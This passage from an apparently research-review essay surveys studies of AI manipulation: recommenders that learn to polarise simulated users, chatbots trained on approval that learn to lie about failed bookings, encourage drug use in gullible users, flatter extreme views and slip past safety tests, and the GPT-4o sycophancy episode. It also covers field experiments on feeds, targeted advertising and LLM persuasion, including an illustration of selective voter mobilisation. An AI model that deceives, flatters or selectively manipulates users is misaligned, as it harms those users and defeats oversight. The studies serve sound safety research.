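Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop of meta-learning, which uses machine learning to improve the learning process itself. They used population-based training, in which many learners train in parallel. At regular intervals, the outer loop replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. These learners often failed the test, and failures were more common with larger populations and shorter intervals. Any learner that strays above 0.5 soon has smaller errors than the others, so the outer loop copies it, regardless of why its errors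 are smaller. Success was still measured by forecasting error, so the change in behaviour came entirely from the training method.

Another test suggests that it can be hard to make a system short-sighted even on purpose. The learner plays a game against its own previous move. Defecting raises the current reward by half a point but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. Krueger and colleagues set the learner to maximise only the current reward, so it should always defect. But in three of five runs, a Q-learner with no outer loop kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Because it usually repeated its last move, most of its cooperative moves came just after other cooperative moves, when rewards were high, so it wrongly credited the current move with the benefit of the previous one.

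Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site, where seeing an article makes readers more interested in its topic and readers who dislike the top article visit less often. Every recommender changed its readers, because the simulation was built that way. With the outer loop, the recommender became accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further. The researchers tried to prevent this by rotating the recommenders among separate groups of readers, so that none would benefit from the changes it had made. This "context swapping" largely worked in the unit tests but not on the simulated news site.

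### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, study recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, which can account for how a recommendation affects later rewards. They call it user tampering when such a recommender influences people's interests to gain more engagement. Tampering is "learnable" if influencing interests would raise the expected reward. A recommender "exploits" it if, in at least one situation, it recommends something that the same training would not have taught it if recommendations did not affect people's interests. This second condition is close to the opening section's requirement that manipulative behaviour occur partly because of its effect on people.

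In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a recommender offers a user 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40 per cent chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance of clicking a centrist or right-wing one. Each right-wing article she sees makes her more likely to click left-wing ones, up to a limit of 75 per cent. They based this rule on research in which exposure to opposing views on social media sometimes made people more partisan.

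The recommender, a Q-learner, tracked only how many articles from each source it had shown and how many the user had clicked, with no variable for the user's opinions. It still learned a three-stage strategy. With left-wing users, it first showed left-wing and centrist articles to identify the type of user. It then showed mostly right-wing articles, which these users seldom clicked, and for the second half it showed mostly left-wing ones. It did the reverse for right-wing users. It did not use this strategy on centrists, whom opposing articles did not polarise. It followed the same stages with partisan users it had not been trained on.

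Polarising the woman first could produce more clicks. Suppose that eight right-wing articles are enough to raise her chance of clicking left-wing ones to the limit. She would click about 17 articles if the recommender polarised her first, compared with about 12 if she saw only left-wing ones.

Yet a simple alternative that made random recommendations for the first third of the session, then stuck to whichever source had done best, earned about as much. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training repeatedly led to the polarising strategy when a less harmful one was nearly as good. But about a third of the random recommendations came from the opposing side, so the alternative polarised people a little too, and the comparison does not show how well a recommender could do without polarising anyone.

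### Predicting preference shifts and penalising them

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a way to predict, before a recommender is released, how it will change people's preferences. The method learns from records of what earlier recommenders showed people and what those people chose. The researchers trained a neural network on 7,500 such records, each ten steps long. From a user's history, the network estimates her next preferences, then uses an assumed rule of choice to predict what she will pick. The researchers can then run a new recommender on simulated users to see how their preferences change.

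They tested the method on artificial users whose true preferences they knew. These users chose less randomly when they had certain tastes, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving them towards those tastes. A recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement drove nearly all users' preferences to the same place. One trained to maximise only immediate engagement pushed them in the same direction, but less strongly.

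To discourage this, Carroll and colleagues define some changes in preferences as "safe" and penalise departures from them. Their two reference points are the preferences users start with and those they would develop if recommendations were random. The second accounts for tastes that change anyway, although random recommendations are only a rough substitute for having no recommender. The penalised recommender scores well only if users enjoy its items now and would also have enjoyed them under both sets of reference preferences.

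| Recommender | Engagement now | By initial preferences | By preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Users of the long-term recommender were the most engaged, but with items they would not have wanted earlier. The penalty largely corrected this. It also reduced engagement by about 30 per cent, to below even that of the short-sighted recommender, though Carroll and colleagues describe the reduction as slight. A company paid by the click would therefore have little commercial reason to adopt the penalty.

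The penalised recommender also did well when the researchers trained it using only the network's simulated users. That network includes a variable for preferences, so it explicitly models one kind of mental state. The recommender could shift users' preferences without such a variable, but its designers needed one to detect and limit the shift. This agrees with Dean and Morgenstern's theoretical result that a site needs more information about a person to leave her tastes alone than to change them.

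All three studies use simulated users, which change according to rules the researchers wrote. The studies therefore show that an incentive exists and that standard training methods can act on it, but not that any recommender has such an effect on people. Carroll and colleagues say they chose conditions in which long-term training would act on the incentive, and that real settings may differ.

### Language models trained for approval

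A chatbot can do more to influence people than a recommender, because it writes its own messages. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots to get a thumbs-up from simulated users. They mostly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already received safety training. In each round, it held thousands of conversations, another language model played the users and rated the replies, and training made highly rated kinds of reply more likely. Williams and colleagues tried four settings:

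- Users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewarded it for agreeing. It learned to encourage them.
- Users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool failed without their knowledge. The chatbot learned to claim that it had made the booking, or to talk them out of the trip.
- Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and gave better ratings later if they went ahead and enjoyed it. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks.
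- Users asked political questions that revealed their opinions. The chatbot learned to agree strongly, even with extreme views.

These habits appeared within a few rounds, although nobody had told the model to deceive or flatter. The same happened with models from Google's Gemma 2 family, including one with 27 billion parameters.

Not all users would reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with only 2 per cent of users responding in this way, while the rest preferred sound advice. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2 per cent and to treat everyone else properly. This strategy earns the most approval, because giving everyone the same advice, good or bad, would displease one of the two groups. A contextual bandit finds such differences in the same way, but the app in the theory section could use only the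 time of day, while the chatbot could use anything in a person's description or messages.

These people were fairly easy to find in the experiment because their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the therapist, while the others' descriptions suggested independence. Williams and colleagues report that the result did not depend on this particular cue. But the chatbot still needed some sign that distinguished the two groups, and real people may not provide one so reliably.

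Targeted behaviour is hard to detect. When such users made up 2 per cent of those in training, the trained model scored the same as the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three quarters of the data. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data often helped. In the booking task, however, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings but led it to steer users away from booking, which the filtering model was worse at recognising.

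When the researchers let the model write out private reasoning, it nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. A model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer, so this does not show that the model was thinking about anyone's welfare. The rewards contained only approval, but the model had already learned much about people from text before this training began. The experiment therefore shows that behavioural feedback can be enough to select manipulative behaviour, but it does not show that behavioural data alone could have produced it.

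### From simulated users to real ones

Williams and colleagues avoided using real people because of the cost and the ethical problems. They point instead to a study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human evaluators' ratings led models to mislead evaluators about whether answers to factual and programming questions were correct.

A later study, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), tested similar training on the public, using a chatbot trained to get the "Love" reactions that users can leave on its messages. The researchers randomly assigned users to the original chatbot, a moderately optimised version or an aggressively optimised one, and each version answered at least a million prompts. The more weight training gave to Love reactions, the more of them users left. The aggressive version also began to end conversations unnecessarily, perhaps because people often respond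 warmly to a goodbye. This is good evidence that such training increases approval from real users, and that some of the increase can come from behaviour the developers did not want. But Love reactions do not show whether the chatbot affected users in any other way.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) provides some evidence about those other effects. Across 11 leading models, chatbots endorsed users' actions 50 per cent more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In the paper's experiments, brief conversations with a sycophantic model left people more convinced they were right in a personal conflict, less willing to repair the relationship and more trusting of the model. According to the paper, developers therefore have little reason to reduce sycophancy, and training on users' approval can increase it.

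Sycophancy may also have causes other than user approval. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that models trained to sound warm made more errors, and that the increase was larger when the user had stated a belief. Those models had not been trained on user feedback, so a friendly style may be enough to make a model defer to people.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

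On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. According to an earlier OpenAI post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

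The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the problem. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the sycophancy worse.

User approval also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI tried the new version on a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. Its automated evaluations generally looked good too, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company gave more weight to the users' response and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. So the same bias towards agreeable answers affected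 both the training and the A/B test.

This is the clearest example of approval signals contributing to a change in how a widely used system treated people. How much they contributed is much less clear, because OpenAI had made several changes at once and called its explanation an early assessment. The company also published no measurements of what users came to believe or do as a result. *Position* (2026) argues that any training that rewards affirmation and judges results over a short period will tend to produce sycophancy, so the episode was not a rare accident. The simulations support this argument, but the episode adds only a little support because it is a single case with several possible causes.

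### Are deployed systems too short-sighted to manipulate?

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that recommenders have traditionally chosen whatever a user is most likely to want now. A system that is not rewarded for later clicks has no direct incentive to change people's tastes. It may still change them as a side effect, as the short-sighted recommender did in Carroll and colleagues' simulation. This is not manipulation by the opening section's definition, because the system does not choose items for their effect on the user's later tastes.

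This objection is a good one against claims that ordinary feeds learn to reshape people's preferences over months, but it is weaker against claims about flattery and deception, which can earn approval immediately. Williams and colleagues got their results by training the chatbot over only one or two conversational steps. When they tried up to ten, training became unstable and did not make the harmful behaviour much worse.

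Companies can also introduce a longer horizon when they choose between versions of a system. Suppose version A of a feed gets ten clicks a day from each user. Version B gets only nine a day in the first week, but it narrows people's tastes and gets eleven a day from then on. A one-week A/B test would favour A by 70 clicks per user to 63, but a four-week test would favour B by 294 to 280. Both versions could be completely short-sighted, and nobody running the test would need to know why B won. The test would play the same role as the outer loop in population-based training.

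The comparison with Krueger and colleagues also suggests that this effect should be weak when a company tests few versions. Their outer loop repeatedly compared many learners and copied the best ones, whereas a company that tests three versions a month has far fewer chances to find one that happens to change people profitably. The effect should also be weak if the company picks a version at random for every visit, because A and B then share equally the benefit of the tastes B has created, as in context swapping. B gets that benefit if each person stays on the same version throughout the test. None of these studies tested whether A/B tests at real companies have selected for changes in users, so this part of the reply is an argument by analogy.

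Retraining could have a similar effect through the same mistake that the short-sighted Q-learner made in the game against itself. If a feed has shown people a lot of football and they have come to like it, its records will contain many clicks on football. A new model trained on those records will recommend more football, crediting football with clicks that come partly from a taste the earlier recommendations helped create. This can sustain a change that has already started, but it does not make the model search for new ways to change people.

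Some recommenders now use reinforcement learning and do not necessarily optimise only for immediate reactions. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes one that learns directly from users' reactions to videos. In A/B tests, this training increased time spent in the app by 0.3 per cent and time spent watching by 0.6 per cent. The developers had previously trained the system to score well on a separate model that predicted users' reactions, and found that it could exploit that model's errors. They argue that real feedback reduces this risk because it directly reflects what users prefer. Real feedback does remove the predictive model's errors, but it does not prevent the system from changing users' preferences.

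## Field experiments: feeds, mass messages and targeted advertising

Simulations cannot show how much a message, a feed or an advert changes real people, so researchers have run randomised trials on several large platforms. The effect per person is usually small, but across so many users it can still change a large number of people.

### Sixty-one million reminders to vote

On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, Facebook put a message about voting at the top of users' news feeds. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) reports the results. About 60 million adults saw a "social message" with a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button, a count of how many people had clicked it, and pictures of up to six friends who had. Another 611,000 saw the same message without the pictures, and 613,000 saw no message.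 The researchers matched 6.3 million of these users to public voting records.

The social message raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points compared with no message (standard error 0.17, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.06 to 0.72). The message without pictures had no measurable effect (0.00, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.55 to 0.55). These intervals are wide for such a large experiment because precision depends mainly on the smallest group. If the researchers found voting records at the same rate in every group, they had records for only about 63,000 people in the control group.

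Bond and colleagues estimate that the message directly produced 60,000 extra votes. That is 0.39 per cent of the roughly 15 million users whom they could match to a voting record, as they left out the rest of the 60 million. Applying the confidence interval to those 15 million users gives a range of about 9,000 to 111,000 votes.

They attribute another 280,000 votes to people whose close friends had received the message, for a total of 340,000, or 0.14 per cent of the voting-age population. This larger part is less certain. Each close friend who got the message seemed to raise a user's chance of voting by 0.224 percentage points. When the researchers shuffled the messages among users at random, which removed any real effect, 95 per cent of the results fell between −0.181 and 0.174. The estimate is only slightly outside that range, and the researchers admit that their cut-off for a "close"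 friend was arbitrary. *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) reports a repeat of the experiment during the 2012 presidential election. A conference abstract covering both trials, AAAS's *A 120 Million Person Follow-Up to a 61 Million Person Experiment* (2015), again concludes that strong ties are instrumental in getting people to vote.

Bond and colleagues point out that George Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. A voting reminder sent to everyone need not favour either side, but one sent selectively could. Suppose someone sends it to 230,000 people in a group where 80 per cent of voters prefer one candidate. Raising turnout by 0.39 percentage points would produce about 900 extra votes, roughly 720 for that candidate and 180 for the opponent, a net gain of about 540. The sender would need to know how the group tends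 to vote, which past district results could show, but not why any member votes that way.

The software needed only a list of each user's friends and a record of who had clicked the button. Researchers who knew the literature on social influence came up with the idea of showing friends' faces, but a company with no theory that tested the message with and without faces would have chosen the same version, because only the one with faces worked.

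### Hiding cheerful posts

For a week in January 2012, Facebook hid some posts from the news feeds of 689,003 users (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014, *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*). Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a standard list. In one group, each positive post had a 10 to 90 per cent chance of being hidden whenever the user loaded the feed. In another group, the same applied to negative posts. For two control groups, Facebook hid a similar share of posts at random.

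When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points (95 per cent interval about 0.07 to 0.13, calculated from the published test statistic). Their share of negative words rose by 0.04 points (0.01 to 0.07). Hiding negative posts had the opposite effects, of similar size. The average user wrote about 177 words during the week, so a fall of 0.1 points is about one fewer positive word that week for every six people.

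The paper gives the smallest of these effects as d = 0.001, which looks like a misprint, since the test statistic beside it implies about 0.01. Both figures are tiny, but Kramer and colleagues calculate that even 0.001 would have corresponded to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across Facebook in early 2013.

The experiment measured words, which are weak evidence of feelings. Someone whose feed looks gloomy may keep good news to herself without being any sadder. Kramer and colleagues rightly argue that simple mimicry cannot explain why hiding positive posts made people use more negative words, but tact might. The effect on how much people wrote was larger. Users shown fewer positive posts wrote 3.3 per cent fewer words, so a company that wanted people to post more would have had a commercial reason to leave those posts in.

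The users had agreed to Facebook's general data policy, but nobody had asked them about this experiment. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor, Verma, wrote that the data collection may not have been fully consistent with the principles of informed consent and letting participants opt out.

### What engagement ranking selects

Most large platforms order their feeds by predicted engagement, the chance that a user will click, reply, share or linger. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) estimated the chance of each of ten such reactions to a post.

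In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) examined whether Twitter users would choose the same posts for themselves as the algorithm chose for them. They recruited 806 users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten posts that the algorithm would have shown each person and the ten most recent posts from accounts that person followed. The participants then answered questions about all of the posts in random order.

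The algorithm's posts expressed more anger than the recent ones (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (by 0.24), and left readers feeling worse about their opponents (by 0.17). All three results had p < 0.001. Participants were slightly more likely to want the algorithm's posts than the recent ones overall (0.06, p = 0.022), but less likely to want its political posts (−0.18, p = 0.005). Twitter had found in its own tests that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site.

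This is some evidence that engagement ranking works against people's own judgement, which the opening section's definition of manipulation requires and most field experiments do not measure. It is not conclusive, since people may enjoy political quarrels more than they admit in surveys. Milli and colleagues also found a drawback to ranking by what people say they want. When they picked the ten posts that each person valued most, hostility fell mainly towards the reader's own side and stayed about the same towards opponents. Posts from the other side also became rarer. They chose from only about twenty posts per person, so a platform with millions might do better.

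### Changing the feed

Milli and colleagues asked people how single posts made them feel, so their study does not show whether a feed has longer-lasting effects on attitudes. Researchers commonly measure such effects by looking at affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other. To measure this gap, they often ask people to rate each party's supporters on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100.

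During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, on a series of experiments published from 2023. One replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that this substantially changed the political content people saw and made them use the platforms less, but had no detectable effect on their polarisation or political attitudes. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that other experiments, which removed reshared posts, demoted like-minded sources or removed political adverts, also left political attitudes unchanged.

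#### Demoting hostile posts

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 Americans in the summer of 2024. A language model identified political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as hostility towards the other party's supporters or support for political violence. After three days without changes, the extension moved these posts down some people's feeds for a week, which cut exposure to them by 91 per cent. In a parallel experiment, it added similar posts and raised exposure by 23 per cent.

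People who saw fewer such posts became 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party (95 per cent interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who saw more became 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Most participants (74 per cent) noticed no effect on their experience of X. Those who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger while reading, by about 5 points out of 100, but the survey after the experiment found no lasting difference in emotions. The version in *Science*, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), also reports a change in warmth of more than 2 points.

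The classifier applied the same eight criteria to the posts in every feed, without assessing the participants. The experimenters did not need to know how any particular participant would react. This is evidence that a general rule can shift a population, but not that a system could have discovered the rule from clicks, because the criteria came from earlier research on threats to democracy.

#### Switching X's algorithm on and off

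Gauthier and colleagues tested X's own algorithm in the summer of 2023 by paying 4,965 American users to keep a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological, for about seven weeks. Some participants therefore had to switch feeds, while others kept the one they already used. The effects below are in standard deviations, with 95 per cent intervals where the paper's text includes them.

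| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 (0.03 to 0.25) | −0.06 (−0.12 to 0.01) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 (0.02 to 0.20) | +0.04 (p = 0.15) |
| Belief that criminal investigations of Donald Trump were unacceptable | +0.08 (0.01 to 0.16) | 0.00 (p = 0.99) |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 (0.03 to 0.21) | +0.01 (p = 0.77) |
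| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 (p = 0.82) | 0.00 (p = 0.88) |

Switching the algorithm on made people's opinions on current issues more conservative, but switching it off did not reverse this. For example, people who moved to the algorithmic feed were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively (1.8 to 13.0). The algorithm showed people more posts by political activists and fewer by news organisations, and it favoured conservative posts over liberal ones. Posts in the algorithmic feed had an average of 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed.

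This is the best evidence from these experiments that a deployed feed can change political opinions. But if the algorithm picked posts only for engagement, the change was a side effect rather than manipulation.

#### Six months on three platforms

Stray and colleagues ran a longer test, from September 2024 to February 2025. Their browser extension changed the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 people in one of five ways, or left the feeds unchanged. The first two promoted posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of these also demoted toxic posts. The third promoted posts that challenged stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans. The fourth replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both the average Republican and the average Democrat would value, and the fifth added news from reliable sources.

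Taken together, the five rankings reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations (p < 0.05). The gap between the two thermometer ratings, which is part of that index, fell by about 1.5 degrees. People spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for partisan violence.

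Taken individually, only two of the rankings significantly reduced polarisation, the one that also demoted toxic posts and the one that added news. The ranking that came closest to modelling what people would think of a post, based on how each party's average supporter would receive it, did not significantly reduce it. With this many comparisons and such small effects, that does not show it was worse than the others.

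### Why some experiments changed attitudes and others did not

Removing nine tenths of the most hostile posts changed how people felt about the other party, while replacing the whole algorithm did not. Part of the reason is that removing the posts is a much stronger treatment. Piccardi and colleagues argue that a chronological feed, or one with fewer like-minded sources, alters hostile content only indirectly. Someone who sees fewer posts from their own side, for example, may still see plenty of insults.

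The results also depend on which attitude the researchers measured. A University of St.Gallen summary of the X experiment suggests that opinions about current issues shift faster than party identity, which may take much longer than a few weeks to change. Many people had supported one party for years before the experiment, but had less settled views on a new criminal investigation.

Gauthier and colleagues also attribute the contrast between switching an algorithm on and switching it off to the accounts people follow. People who moved to the algorithmic feed started following conservative activists it had shown them. In a chronological feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts would have been 9 percentage points higher for these people than for those who had never switched (2.6 to 15.5). Someone who leaves the algorithm after years of use therefore still follows many of the accounts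 it recommended. If so, the Meta experiments may have measured the small effect of stopping an algorithm after most of its influence had already occurred.

This is plausible but unproven. In the X experiment, the people who began with the chronological feed had chosen it, and they may respond to new content differently from other users. The contrast remained after Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other measured characteristics, but they acknowledge they could not rule out differences in personality.

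Small effects are also easy to miss. A simple comparison needs about 17,400 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.03 standard deviations. Stray and colleagues needed fewer, partly because they compared people's answers with the same people's answers from before the experiment. A null result from a smaller or cruder study does not rule out an effect of this size.

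### Whole networks, long periods and private tests

All these experiments changed the feeds of only a small fraction of users. If an algorithm rewards angry posts, people may learn to write more of them, and these posts will then appear in chronological feeds too. Comparing the two kinds of feed misses this effect because it is present in both. Stray and colleagues expect their rankings to reduce polarisation more if a platform adopts them for everyone, since people who post would have a reason to write differently. That could happen, but some might instead learn to write posts that fool the classifier.

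Comparing the two groups also leaves out any effect the message had through friends. In the voting experiment, 98 per cent of users received the social message, so most people in the control group had friends who had seen it and may have encouraged them to vote. Bond and colleagues therefore had to estimate the effect on friends separately.

Another limit is duration, since six months is long for a field experiment but short compared with the years people spend on a platform. Participants also drop out. Of the 17,095 people who installed Stray and colleagues' extension, 3,739 answered the final survey, though the researchers found no significant differences between those who left and those who stayed.

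Outsiders also see only some of the experiments. CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), a commentary from New York University's centre for research on social media and politics, notes that such experiments generally need the platform's collaboration, which is rare. Browser extensions avoid that need, but they work only on computers and can only reorder posts the platform has already sent, unless researchers find extra ones elsewhere. Platforms also run their own tests and choose which to publish. The emotional contagion study, for instance, began as an internal Facebook test of whether emotional posts were more engaging. The published results therefore cannot show how large an effect a company could get by searching thousands of interventions for the most effective.

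### Matching adverts to personality

The voting message followed the same template for everyone. Advertisers often try to do better by sending different messages to different people, and some have tried to choose each person's message based on their personality.

In the best-known field test, Sandra Matz and colleagues reported in 2017 on Facebook campaigns that reached 3.5 million people. In the magazine article *A Semi-Technical Investigation Into Whether Artificial Intelligence Can Control Our Minds (Yet)*, Svetlichnaya (2020) gives the result as 40 per cent more clicks and 50 per cent more purchases for adverts that matched a person's estimated openness or extraversion. These were the largest gains across three experiments, measured against mismatched or untailored adverts. Facebook did not let advertisers select people by personality, so Matz and colleagues used Likes associated with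 a trait. The "profile" was therefore a list of Likes with a psychological label, and a response model could have used the same Likes without the label.

Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected in 2018 that Facebook had not delivered the adverts at random. An advertiser chooses an audience, but Facebook's software tends to show the advert to the members of that audience who seem likely to respond. Two adverts aimed at the same audience can therefore reach different kinds of people.

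Some invented figures show how this can mislead. Suppose that half of an audience of extraverts are keen shoppers, who buy at a rate of 3 per cent whichever advert they see, and the other half buy at 1 per cent. The software shows the "extravert" advert mostly to keen shoppers, who make up 80 per cent of its viewers, and shows the "introvert" advert equally to both groups. Viewers of the first advert will buy at a rate of 2.6 per cent, and viewers of the second at 2 per cent. Matching the advert to personality therefore seems to raise the purchase rate by 30 per cent, even though the two adverts are equally persuasive.

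Matz and colleagues replied that Facebook's optimisation was highly unlikely to explain their results. They have a point, because software that found better customers for one advert would raise that advert's sales among introverts as well as extraverts, and would not make each advert do best with its own audience. But delivery software can also learn which people respond to which advert, and this could produce the matching pattern. The reply makes it less likely that the whole effect is an artefact, but measuring how much of it is due to personality would require assigning individual people to adverts at random. The delivery software is itself a purely statistical system that steers adverts towards responsive people, and the experiment cannot separate its contribution from that of the psychological targeting.

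### A profile compared with the best message

A mismatched advert is also a weak baseline, because an advertiser without profiles would send everyone whichever advert had sold best in a test. Suppose that advert A sells to 6 in 1,000 people who are high in openness and 4 in 1,000 who are low, that advert B does the reverse, and that the two groups are the same size. Perfect matching sells to 6 in 1,000, which is 50 per cent better than perfect mismatching. But sending either advert to everyone sells to 5 in 1,000, so matching improves on that by only 20 per cent.

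Real profiles are far from perfect. Openness predicted from Likes has a correlation of 0.43 with openness measured by questionnaire. If both scores follow a bell curve, the predictions would place only about 64 per cent of people on the correct side of the average. Sales would then be about 5.3 in 1,000, which is 6 per cent more than if everyone were sent the same advert.

Researchers can use response data to match messages to people without a theory of personality. Ben Tappin and colleagues tested this in 2023 with American adverts about policy issues. They measured how various messages affected different kinds of people, then used machine learning to pick a message for each new person. In one study, this beat simpler strategies, including sending everyone the message that had tested best, by an average of 70 per cent or more. However, the advantage appeared mainly for one of two policies,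 and they found no evidence that using more than one characteristic of each person helped. In a second study, where they also used the method to choose which policy to talk about, the advantage was smaller. Participants in these survey experiments saw the messages because they had agreed to take part, so the effects could be weaker outside a survey.

The method is a form of uplift modelling. Its success suggests that a campaign can get much of the benefit of targeting from one ordinary characteristic and a record of earlier responses. No field experiment has used the same adverts and random delivery to compare this method with psychological profiling.

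Commercial figures suggest the same but are harder to interpret. According to Svetlichnaya, Pinterest increased engagement by 48 per cent by making its recommendations more relevant, about the same relative gain as Matz and colleagues reported. In a 2009 study of 6 million search users, Microsoft researchers found that grouping people by past behaviour raised the chance of a click on an advert by 670 per cent. Click rates started below 1 per cent, however, and neither figure is a treatment effect on purchases.

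### Cambridge Analytica

The British consultancy Cambridge Analytica compiled data on tens of millions of Facebook users, used the data to predict their personality scores, and said it had tailored Republican messages to those scores in the 2016 US election. Its chief executive, Alexander Nix, said a gun-rights advert might show a burglary to anxious, conscientious people, and a father and son hunting to people who cared about tradition.

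There was never much reason to believe this had worked well. Svetlichnaya reports that the company offered no public evidence, and that Alex Kogan, the data scientist who had helped it collect the data, did not believe anyone could classify people's personalities effectively in this way. She also cites a 2019 study by Lennart Krotzek, in which adverts that matched voters' personalities improved their feelings about a candidate but did not make them more likely to change their vote.

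The US Federal Trade Commission concluded in 2019 that Cambridge Analytica had obtained Facebook users' information by deception. Britain's Information Commissioner reported in October 2020 that the company's methods were mostly well known and used commonly available technology. She thought its models were probably much less accurate for people whose data had not been used to train them, and internal messages showed that some staff also doubted the models. Neither inquiry tested whether the adverts had changed any votes.

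## Persuasion trials: do language models gain from knowing the person?

The advertisers in the field experiments chose among prewritten messages. A language model can write a new message for each reader and answer her objections, so it could make far more use of information about her. If influence depended on modelling the individual, a model with this information should persuade her much better than the same model without it.

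Early trials gave mixed results. In one, Hackenburg and Margetts gave a language model ten demographic facts about each participant, such as age, race and party, and had it tailor political messages to them. Tailoring did not make the messages more persuasive. Teeny and Matz objected that the model had not tailored the messages enough, and that demographic facts are a poor substitute for psychological traits. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts accept the first point but answer the second by saying that demographic facts strongly shape political attitudes and are what campaigns actually have.

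Tailoring did better in trials that used personality data. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) describes two. Sandra Matz and colleagues found that ChatGPT's messages had significantly more influence when they matched people's psychological profiles. Almog Simchon and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite political adverts to suit different personalities, and found the tailored versions slightly more persuasive than generic ones.

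### What makes a conversation persuasive

A much larger trial compared personal data with other ways of making a model persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the UK. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. Most then chatted for about nine minutes on average with a model that tried to move them towards a set position, and rated the statement again. On average, the chats moved people 9.4 points further towards that position than a control group.

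The researchers varied the model, its training, its instructions and its information about the participant, so they could estimate what each contributed.

| Change | Added persuasion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.59 |
| A newer release of GPT-4o instead of an older one, thought to be the same size | 3.50 |
| Picking replies by predicted belief change, in open-source models | 2.32 |
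| Picking replies by predicted belief change, in leading commercial models | 0.63 |
| Instructions to provide facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Information about the participant | 0.43 |

The gain from personal information is probably real, since its 95 per cent interval runs from 0.22 to 0.64 points, but it is only about a twentieth of the average effect. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods: putting the participant's rating and written explanation into the model's instructions, training models on conversations that included personal data, and giving such data to the system that picked the replies. No method added more than one point. The two training-based methods also used nine further facts, including the participant's ideology, political knowledge and confidence in her opinion. The complaint about thin demographic data has less force here because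 the models had the participant's own account of what she believed and why, though they did not have a personality profile.

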